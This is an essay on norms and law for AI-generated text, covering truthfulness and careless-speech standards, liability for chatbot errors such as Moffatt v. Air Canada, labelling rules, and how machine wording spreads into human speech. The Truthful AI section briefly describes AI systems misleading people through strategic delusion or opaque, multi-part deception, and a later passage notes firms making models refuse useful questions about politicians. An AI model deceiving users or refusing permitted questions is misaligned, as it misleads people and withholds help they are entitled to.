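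Communities of this kind need their members' cooperation. Stack Overflow tells users to report suspected AI answers as plagiarism, which lets it enforce a new rule through an existing offence. Yelp and Medium, a site for essays, rely partly on showing suspected AI text to fewer people, which does less harm than deleting it if the suspicion is wrong. A user who checks and rewrites a machine's answer probably won't be caught, so in such cases the rule has to work mainly as a social norm.

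### Truth without a truthful speaker

Moderation deals with posts that other people can see. A chatbot's private answer about a refund needs a standard as well, and the obvious one is that it should be true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate this standard from honesty. In their terms, for every statement S:

- a system is *honest* if it states S only when it believes S;
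- a system is *truthful* if it states S only when S is true.

They prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, because checking truthfulness doesn't require finding out what a system believes. A developer could escape a test of honesty by building a system too opaque for anyone to read its beliefs. Training could also cause what they call strategic delusion, where a system rewarded both for being honest and for saying something false but convenient earns both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. And a system made of many parts could mislead people without any part contradicting its own beliefs, just as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be untrue.

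Nobody knows the whole truth, however, so Evans and colleagues weaken the standard. Judges often can't be certain that a statement is false, so the standard covers statements that are *unacceptably likely* to be false. It would also be unfair to condemn a statement that all the available information supported, so the standard is limited to *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A judge considers what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the subject demands, but not why the system made the statement.

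The shoe shop's chatbot told a customer that she could return boots bought in the sale. This was false whichever returns policy the chatbot had been given. If it could read the current policy, the answer was also negligent. If the shop had supplied only last year's policy, which did allow such returns, the chatbot may have done as well as any system could, and the fault was probably the shop's.

This standard becomes stricter as technology improves. Evans and colleagues wrote when the leading language model was GPT-3, which often repeated popular misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The same mistake could now be negligent, even if it was excusable then.

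Evans and colleagues also want stricter standards for AI than for people. The threat of a damaged reputation and laws that require an intention to deceive don't work directly on machines. Using software instead of human accomplices also frees a swindler from the risk that one of them will report him. A high standard may also be less burdensome for machines than for people. Developers can test a system before releasing it and record everything it writes. Few people would accept such surveillance of their own conversations, and many value their freedom to tell a small lie to protect their privacy.

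One drawback of this proposal is that it would rule out some useful falsehoods. Evans and colleagues think most of this loss can be avoided if systems label stories as fiction, decline to answer some questions, or are allowed a few controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order. A more serious danger is that somebody has to decide what is true. Anyone can check a statement about a returns policy by reading the policy, but a government with the power to judge statements about history or public health could use it for censorship. Evans and colleagues recognise this danger. They recommend that systems stay free to put forward unconventional theories and that judges not follow earlier verdicts too closely, but these safeguards would help only if the government respected them.

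### Speech that is careless without being false

An answer can be bad even if everything in it is true. For example, a user might ask whether she can take two medicines together, and the chatbot might correctly describe what each one does but leave out a dangerous interaction. Evans and colleagues exclude such cases because a vaguer standard that covered them would be hard to enforce. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, include them in what they call *careless speech*.

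Text is careless speech in their sense if it answers a factual question, an average user would reasonably take it as factual, and it has at least one of several faults. It may:

- contain errors or inventions;
- draw on a single viewpoint where there are several established ones;
- leave out vital context;
- give no sign of uncertainty where there is good reason for doubt;
- lack references, or cite sources that don't support it.

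Wachter and colleagues think only people can fail to care, so they blame the design decisions of the companies that provide the models. For example, a company may train its model on raters' preferences, and some evidence suggests that raters prefer a confident tone. The companies also advertise their chatbots as knowledgeable helpers, but warn in easily missed notices that the answers may be wrong.

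Wachter and colleagues are concerned with harm that builds up slowly. A slightly wrong date does little harm to one user, but if millions of people rely on the same few models, small errors and omissions can spread into textbooks, research and the training data of later models. Existing law deals mainly with more direct harms, such as libel or injury. Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They propose a new legal duty on providers to reduce careless speech, and cite in support a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box.

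Their standard has the advantage of catching the answer about the two medicines. It would be much harder to apply to a question about the causes of the First World War, where every short answer leaves out context that some historian considers vital. There is no neutral baseline for a general-purpose model, so a court would have to pick a baseline when deciding which viewpoints a fair answer should include. A duty to cite sources that support the answer would be easier to enforce, because anyone could check by reading them.

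### When a court asks what the speaker knew

Some legal tests work only if the speaker has a mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a newspaper falsely reports that a senator took bribes, her lawyers can search the reporter's notes and emails for signs that he knew the report was false.

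Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, consider a user who asks a language model to list somebody's crimes and receives a list of crimes that never happened, complete with dates. If the victim is the senator, the test fails as follows:

1. She has to prove what the speaker knew or suspected.
2. The model produced the words, but according to Ayres and Balkin it has no intentions, so it makes no sense to ask whether it acted with malice.
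3. The developer's employees do have intentions, but probably none of them chose the words or saw them in advance, so none of them knew that the list was false.
4. She can't show that anyone had the required state of mind, so she loses, though she might have won against a reporter who invented the same list.

A private citizen usually has an easier task, because she only has to show negligence. But even this test traditionally compares the speaker with a careful journalist, who investigates before publishing, and Ayres and Balkin point out that language models don't do this. They suggest comparing the model with a defectively designed product, so that the court would ask whether the people who made and supplied it took reasonable care.

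The law already has two ways of dealing with minds it can't inspect. It can *ascribe* an intention, for instance by presuming that people intend the known consequences of their actions. Or it can apply an *objective standard*, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin want courts to use both, by presuming that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions and by holding the people behind the program to a standard of care. The table shows how they would translate the main legal tests.

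| Test for a human speaker or agent | Test for those who design, maintain or use the AI |
|---|---|
| Acted on purpose, knowingly or recklessly | Failed to take reasonable care |
| Failed to take reasonable care | The same |
| Breached the highest duty of care, such as a trustee's | The same |
| Caused harm, with or without fault | The same |

Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care someone owes. For defamation, reasonable care would include choosing training texts sensibly, filtering harmful output, testing the system, correcting new problems as they appear, and warning users. A notice that a chatbot may make mistakes would not be enough, because a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. If one company trains a model, another adjusts it, and a third offers it to the public, each would owe the duties that fit its role.

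People who use a model still have duties of their own. A user who prompts a model for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, and publishes the result should count as acting with actual malice. Other users should check what a model generates about people before passing it on.

Ayres and Balkin would drop the question about knowledge mainly because it exists to protect human freedom. If speakers had to pay for every honest mistake, many would keep quiet even when they were right. A program isn't afraid of lawsuits and won't censor itself. But the company behind it might be afraid, and could make the model refuse all questions about living politicians, including those with true and useful answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear him. That is true of malicious speakers, but the rule also protects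 honest ones, partly for the sake of their listeners. A negligence test gives companies less reason to make models refuse too much, since a careful company wouldn't have to pay for the remaining errors, but a company unsure what counts as careful may still prefer such a model.

Others would still have courts consider intention. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents stuck to goals and formed strategies, and list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person. Their approach could help where the law punishes a deliberate wrong more severely than a careless one, because a negligence test alone would treat both the same.

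One weakness of a reasonable care standard is that a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen exactly how its system caused the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility, because a company that sells a system knowing its behaviour is hard to predict can at least foresee that it will sometimes behave unpredictably.

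It may also be impossible to find anybody to sue. The blog Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. She argues that for two thousand years such entities have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. A rule for the people behind the output then can't be enforced unless lawmakers require somebody to register as responsible before the agent starts work.

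### The airline and its chatbot

A Canadian case closely resembles the shoe shop's. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. A chatbot on the site said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the week, but the airline refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

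British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It treated Moffatt's complaint as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five parts:

1. *The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.* It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. *The statement was untrue or misleading.* The airline's own web page contradicted it.
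3. *The airline was negligent.* The tribunal found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. *Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.* Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.
5. *The reliance caused a loss.* Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price.

None of the five requires a finding about what the chatbot knew, believed or intended. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

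Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. With interest and the tribunal's fees, the total came to C$812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) is too weak a basis for settling who is liable for AI, though people often cite it as if it had. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been generative AI. The airline also said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, and another company could prepare its defence better.

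The ruling is least helpful on the third point. The tribunal didn't discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot or how much testing would have been enough. It mainly noted that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one page against another. Suppose a shop tests a chatbot thoroughly and it still gets one in every 10,000 questions wrong. If customers ask two million questions a year, it will misinform about 200 of them. Under a strict reading of negligence, the shop took reasonable care and the 200 customers bear their own losses. If the shop is responsible for everything on its website, as the tribunal's wording suggests, it has to pay them all. Making the shop pay seems fairer in a case like this, because it saves money by using the chatbot and can spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers.

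### Labels

Lawmakers also require labels, which tell people where content came from without forbidding it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

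China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, in force since September 2025, are broader. They apply to every kind of generated content and to its distribution in any public online space. Gao and colleagues knew of no other country with nationwide rules of this kind when they wrote.

Fisher and colleagues regard labelling as "a new application of this old idea" that audiences deserve to know where a claim comes from. The old idea doesn't explain every labelling rule, though. A norm against deception gives someone a reason to add a label only if people might otherwise be misled about something that matters to them. The platforms that Gao and colleagues studied divide quite neatly on this point:

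- YouTube, TikTok, Vimeo and Meta's three platforms require labels mainly on content that looks real, and exempt what is clearly unrealistic. This is the old norm against deception.
- DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv require labels where AI did much of the creative work, even if the picture shows a dragon. They want to protect human artists and show who made what, which resembles the old norm against taking credit for somebody else's work.
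- OnlyFans and Pixabay require a label on all AI-generated content.

The last rule is the hardest to derive from older norms. People don't expect a label on a speech that a speechwriter drafted or a letter that a secretary improved. If they expect one on a harmless machine-made picture that would fool nobody and that nobody claims credit for, they are holding machines to a norm they have never applied to each other. China's general duty imposes the same kind of norm.

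It is less clear whether this new duty has become a social norm. Enough people would have to label their content, expect others to do the same, and disapprove of those who don't. Platforms mostly respond to a missing label by adding one themselves, and only five mention penalties for users who repeatedly fail to disclose. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work is wrongly labeled, although a photographer whose picture is wrongly labeled "made with AI" may lose more than a user who forgets to label AI content.

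The European exception for edited text suggests that labels also serve to warn readers that there may be no one responsible for a text. A newspaper may publish a machine-written article on an election without a label if a person has reviewed it and the newspaper accepts responsibility for it. Readers then know whom to blame for errors, even though they don't know that a machine wrote the article. The exception depends on careful review, but an editor who approves 500 articles a day has probably read very few of them, and readers have no way of telling.

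## How machine text changes the norms meant to govern it

A label can disclose that a document is machine-written, but readers reuse phrases from the document without the label. A teacher, for example, may use a phrase from a labelled article in her own report, where her colleagues will judge it as hers. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this *provenance laundering*, and argue that disclosure rules can't fully deal with it because phrases outlive the documents in which they first appeared. If enough people adopt enough phrases this way, machine text may change what people consider normal, including the standards by which they judge machine text. People who test models against human norms usually assume that those norms don't change.

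### From suggestion to habit

Liapis and Panagopoulos call it *recursive semantic normalization* when machine-generated wording enters human practice, stays there, and influences what people write next. A phrase has to pass through four stages and can drop out at any of them. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to help her comment on a history essay.

1. *Generation.* The chatbot proposes several wordings. Its training makes some of them likely and others very unlikely, so the developer has already narrowed the teacher's choice.
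2. *Selection.* The teacher judges the proposals by the standards of her school and keeps one, "demonstrates a nuanced understanding of the causes of the war".
3. *Uptake.* She pastes the phrase into her comment, or writes it from memory a month later without any help.
4. *Persistence.* Colleagues copy the phrase, or the school adds it to a bank of comments. If the pupil reads it once and throws the essay away, the process ends there.

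People often use machine text as a matter of routine. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study of peer reviews at AI conferences that found more machine-modified text in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those by less confident reviewers.

A chatbot's effect on writing is the difference between how people write now and how they would have written without it. If teachers would have used a phrase anyway, word counts will not change, even though the chatbot now helps keep the phrase in use. Where the chatbot favours a different phrase, small effects can add up. If that phrase starts out unused, replaces 5% of the remaining alternatives each year, and nobody switches back, it will account for 40% of the relevant comments after ten years and 64% after twenty.

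Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge that schools and dictionaries also standardised language. They think generative AI differs because it suggests new wording while someone is looking for words, and because a few models suggest similar wording to a great many people. Thousands of teachers who have never met may therefore gradually adopt the same phrase. A teacher also can't easily find out why a chatbot tends to suggest "nuanced", though she could look up who edited a dictionary.

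### When a phrase becomes a norm

A popular phrase is still only a regularity. Liapis and Panagopoulos give three markers that it has become a norm, which the teacher's phrase could acquire as follows:

- *Correction.* A head of department changes a colleague's "understands why the war started" to "demonstrates a nuanced understanding of the causes of the war", as if the plainer version were a mistake.
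- *Expectation.* Teachers expect each other to use the phrase and believe that others expect it of them. A parent who doesn't find it in a school report asks what was wrong with the essay.
- *Codification.* An exam board puts the phrase in its marking guide as the description of top-grade work.

Nobody in this story needs to know that the phrase came from a chatbot. The story is invented, and Liapis and Panagopoulos offer a similar one about marking guides without claiming that it has happened.

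Expectation is the most convincing of these markers because it is close to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. One pedant can correct people for not using a form that nobody else cares about, and an organisation can codify a rule that its members ignore. But if teachers also came to expect each other to use the phrase, it would be hard to deny that they had a norm.

The main objection to this account is that a distribution is not a norm. A model may produce "nuanced" in nine comments out of ten without making the word correct. Liapis and Panagopoulos agree, but reply that the model supplies only candidates, and that people turn some of them into norms by adopting them, expecting them and correcting departures from them. The candidates also come from text shaped by earlier norms, so they tend to look acceptable from the start.

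Liapis and Panagopoulos see human checking as one stage of the loop. They argue that people now choose among alternatives that a developer's decisions helped to produce, and that people may have learned their standards of choice partly from earlier machine text. This is their answer to a possible objection that the resulting norms are entirely human because people make every decision that counts.

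This is a good answer, but it supports a fairly modest conclusion. It undermines the use of the head of department's judgement as *independent* evidence of how well the chatbot writes. She can still decide that the phrase is pompous and cross it out. People have always judged language by standards they picked up from teachers, newspapers and friends, and nobody thinks this makes their judgements worthless.

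### How much machine-assisted text people read

The process can't get far unless people see a lot of machine wording, as they now do in biomedical research. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words, such as "delves", "potential" and "these", that had become unusually common in abstracts by 2024. For each word or set of words, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many papers would have contained it if language models had not become popular.

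Let q be the share of papers that contain a word, h the share expected from people writing alone, m the share among papers written with a model's help, and b the share of papers written with such help. Then

q = (1 − b)h + bm, so b = (q − h) / (m − h)

The researchers couldn't observe m, the share of machine-assisted abstracts that contain a given word. But m can't exceed 1, so b, the share of abstracts that involved a model, must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h), where q is the share of all abstracts that contain the word and h is the share expected without models. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts involved a model. Larger sets of words give a better estimate because nearly every machine-assisted abstract contains at least one word from the set. In simulations, the method came within 2 percentage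 points of the true share.

The table compares the results with other estimates that Liapis and Panagopoulos report. Some of the figures count documents and others measure the amount of text, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Type of text | Period | Estimated machine-assisted share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% of abstracts |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts |
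| Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers |
| Peer reviews at several AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5% to 16.9% of the text |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | About 14% of the text |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of the text |

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) gave an earlier, much-quoted estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were machine-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues explain that its method used only q − h, the gap between a word's observed frequency and its expected frequency without machine assistance, so it missed every machine-assisted paper that would have contained the word anyway.

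A paper counts towards the 89% even if a model only tidied one section. When the researchers compared random passages of equal length, they found signs of a model's help in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. They estimated that, for 2025 as a whole, 85% of papers from South Korea and 28% of papers from the United Kingdom were written with some help from a model.

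These figures mainly show exposure. They also show that published language has changed. Papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used to contain the tracked words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups were very close. Still, a scientist whose software inserted "delves" may never use the word herself, and it may be that no editor demanded it.

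The method also assumes that people writing without AI would have followed the old trend. If scientists have begun to write "potential" more often because they keep reading it, the calculation counts their unassisted papers as machine-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues think such effects are smaller and slower than those of direct editing, and their estimates broadly agree with surveys of scientists. But they acknowledge that the assumption becomes less reliable each year.

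### What people say without help

Speech is a better test of whether people have adopted machine wording as their own. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words that language models favour, such as "significant", had become more common in both. However, conference speakers often prepare scripts, which a model may have edited.

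Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided most of this problem by using podcasts. They trained a program to recognise unscripted conversation from the sound, and kept 824,634 episodes. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour, so that the combination matched the trend for "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

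Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted (margin of error 22% to 63%). It was about 9% more common in a sample covering all topics and slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such changes. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

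The podcasts and the experiment are strong evidence that usage changed, at least for single English words. The experiment lasted one session, so it didn't measure whether participants were still using "mug" a week later. Neither study is evidence of a changed norm, because nobody thinks less of a podcast guest for saying "explore" instead of "delve".

Changes in ideas and style would matter more than a fashion for certain words. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite several experiments in which help from a model made writers more alike:

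- Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories seem more creative, but also made the stories more similar to one another.
- Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.
- Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a model that favoured one side of a debate, which shifted both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

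Most experiments of this kind cover a single session and mainly measure what people write while AI help is available. They show that assisted writing changes, but not that members of a community have come to write more alike even without it. Liapis and Panagopoulos found no systematic evidence yet for any of their three markers of a changed norm.

### Why people stopped saying "delve"

The later history of "delve" suggests that machine text doesn't always make human language more like it. In the last six months of the podcast data, to April 2026, people said "delve" 15% less often than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less often in the sample covering all topics. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after media coverage made it known as a sign of ChatGPT. OpenAI's later models also used it less, which probably explains part of the fall. But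 "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

If people did avoid "delve" for this reason, a norm may have formed against sounding like a machine. A fall in use can't prove this, because a speaker might drop a word out of boredom. Finding out whether people expect others to avoid the word, and think less of those who don't, would require a survey.

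A norm against sounding like ChatGPT wouldn't burden everyone equally. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority involved a model, compared with 37% from countries with one. Scientists who use a model to meet the norm of fluent English may break this new norm by doing so. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate words typical of ChatGPT with low skill.

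### Three ways norms about AI can form

In *Shaping new norms for AI*, Baronchelli (2024) wonders whether his imperfect English will soon annoy readers, since ChatGPT could easily have corrected it, or whether they would be suspicious if it had. He describes three ways people might settle such questions. He uses "norm" to include laws as well as conventions.

Formal authorities such as governments can impose and enforce rules, but AI changes faster than law. Baronchelli's cautionary example is a British law of 1865, in force for 31 years, that limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour on country roads and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

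Informal institutions, such as universities and scientific journals, have power only over their own members, but others tend to copy them. After ChatGPT appeared, several leading publishers quickly decided that it couldn't be the author of a paper. Some also told authors to disclose its use, though no rule required them to disclose help from a human proofreader. Baronchelli fears that institutions will copy whoever moved first or has the most prestige, rather than whoever found the best rule. A copied rule may also fail to become a social norm. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that many authors don't disclose their use of a model, so the written rules seem to be well ahead of what authors expect of one another.

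The remaining route is spontaneous emergence, in which people trying to get along with those they deal with arrive at a shared norm that nobody planned. Models and experiments suggest that several alternatives compete at first, perhaps for a long time, until one suddenly wins. The winner isn't necessarily the best, and a committed minority can later overturn it. In one set of experiments with people, this took about a quarter of the group.

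The spread of the word "slop" fits this route quite well, although Baronchelli wrote before it became popular. It refers to AI-generated content, usually produced in bulk, that seems to lack effort, quality or meaning. Users of online forums applied it to AI images in about 2022, when people were also using "AI garbage", "AI pollution" and "AI-generated dross". The programmer Simon Willison promoted "slop" on his blog in May 2024, and Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose it as their word of the year for 2025. No authority assigned the word its meaning, though Willison's promotion and the press clearly helped establish it.

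People act on the disapproval that the word expresses, so that disapproval looks more like a social norm than agreement on the word itself, which is only a naming convention. In 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands took down an AI-generated Christmas advertisement after widespread criticism. In June 2026, a politician in New Brunswick, Canada, read out a chatbot's remarks about its own draft as if they were part of his speech, and some people called for him to resign. Reading out a speechwriter's notes might have drawn the same reaction, so people were probably objecting in part to ordinary carelessness.

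Disapproval of slop is nevertheless a better candidate for a changed norm than anything in the vocabulary studies, because it includes sanctions that people who post AI images can reasonably expect. People also formed this standard in reaction to model output, whereas the teacher's phrase came from such output. Francesco D'Isa, an art curator, objects that most human culture has always been slop and that people have forgotten the bad paintings. If he is right, critics may be applying a stricter standard to machine-made pictures than they have applied to human ones.

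### Do models form norms of their own?

Language models increasingly exchange text with each other as well as with people, so they might develop standards that no human group chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game. They ran 24 copies of the same model, called agents, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained points if their picks matched and lost the same number if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds but didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

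Even so, the groups settled on a single letter with all four models the researchers tried. With three of them, the groups had agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference at the start. With only two letters, M and Q, the researchers could trace how this happened. After a first success, agents nearly always kept the same letter, and after a first failure they nearly always switched. A difference between the letters appeared after an agent had failed twice. With one such history, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Later successes reinforced M's advantage. A developer who tested each agent alone, before it had any history, would have found no bias.

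Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models were drawing on what they had learned about such games in training. The naming game is well known in research, so a model may recognise it and produce the expected ending. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that knowing the ending isn't enough, because the agents still have to adapt to the letters they meet, and an agent that repeated a memorised solution would ignore the course of the game. The reply is fairly persuasive about how a group reaches a *particular* letter, but it doesn't rule out that training taught the models to look for agreement.

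Even if the agreement is genuine, it falls short of a social norm. The agents have something like a convention, since another letter would have served just as well and each agent does better by matching its partner. But Lewis also required people to know what the rest of the population expects, and these agents had no information that a population existed. Nor did any agent disapprove of another. The game's scoring took points from both partners after a mismatch, including the one following the majority. When the researchers added agents that always used a rival letter, the others didn't punish them, and if there were enough newcomers, the whole group switched to that letter. Bicchieri's definition also requires partly conflicting interests, but the partners in this game always won or lost together.

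### Testing a model against people it has influenced

A developer trains a model on people's judgements, releases it, and later tests it or its successor against people's judgements. If many of those people have used the model in the meantime, the test partly measures the model's influence on them.

Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73 out of 9 for appropriateness, while people rated it at 6.43. Suppose many churchgoers ask a chatbot what is proper, and its answers bring the human average down to 5. The model's error falls from 3.70 points to 2.27, although the model hasn't changed. A reaction against machine text would have the opposite effect. If readers learn to dislike a polished style that raters rewarded two years ago, the same model will do worse on a new test.

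Developers could guard against this by keeping ratings from before chatbots became common and also testing new models against them. But people also change their norms for good reasons, so a model that matched the old ratings might be out of date. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest comparing institutions that adopt these tools at different rates, or institutions that allow them with ones that forbid them. If opinions of a phrase change equally in both groups, the chatbot is probably not the cause. Researchers could also randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, as Yakura and colleagues in effect did with the choice of synonym, and then ask them what they consider appropriate.

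New training data raise the same problem. Researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on machine-written text can lose the rarer parts of human language, and one proposed safeguard is to keep adding text written by people. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor, because people now use some of the models' words even when they write or speak without help. Even if it is no longer independent, human language still contains a great deal that no model supplied, and the decline of "delve" suggests that people can reject machine phrasing once they notice it.

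Some standards are less exposed to this feedback than others. A shop's returns policy stays the same until the shop changes it, no matter how many customers come to believe that the shop refunds sale items. No such document defines tact or good style. If a chatbot's letters of condolence gradually teach people what a kind letter sounds like, raters may then score the next model's letters highly for resembling them.
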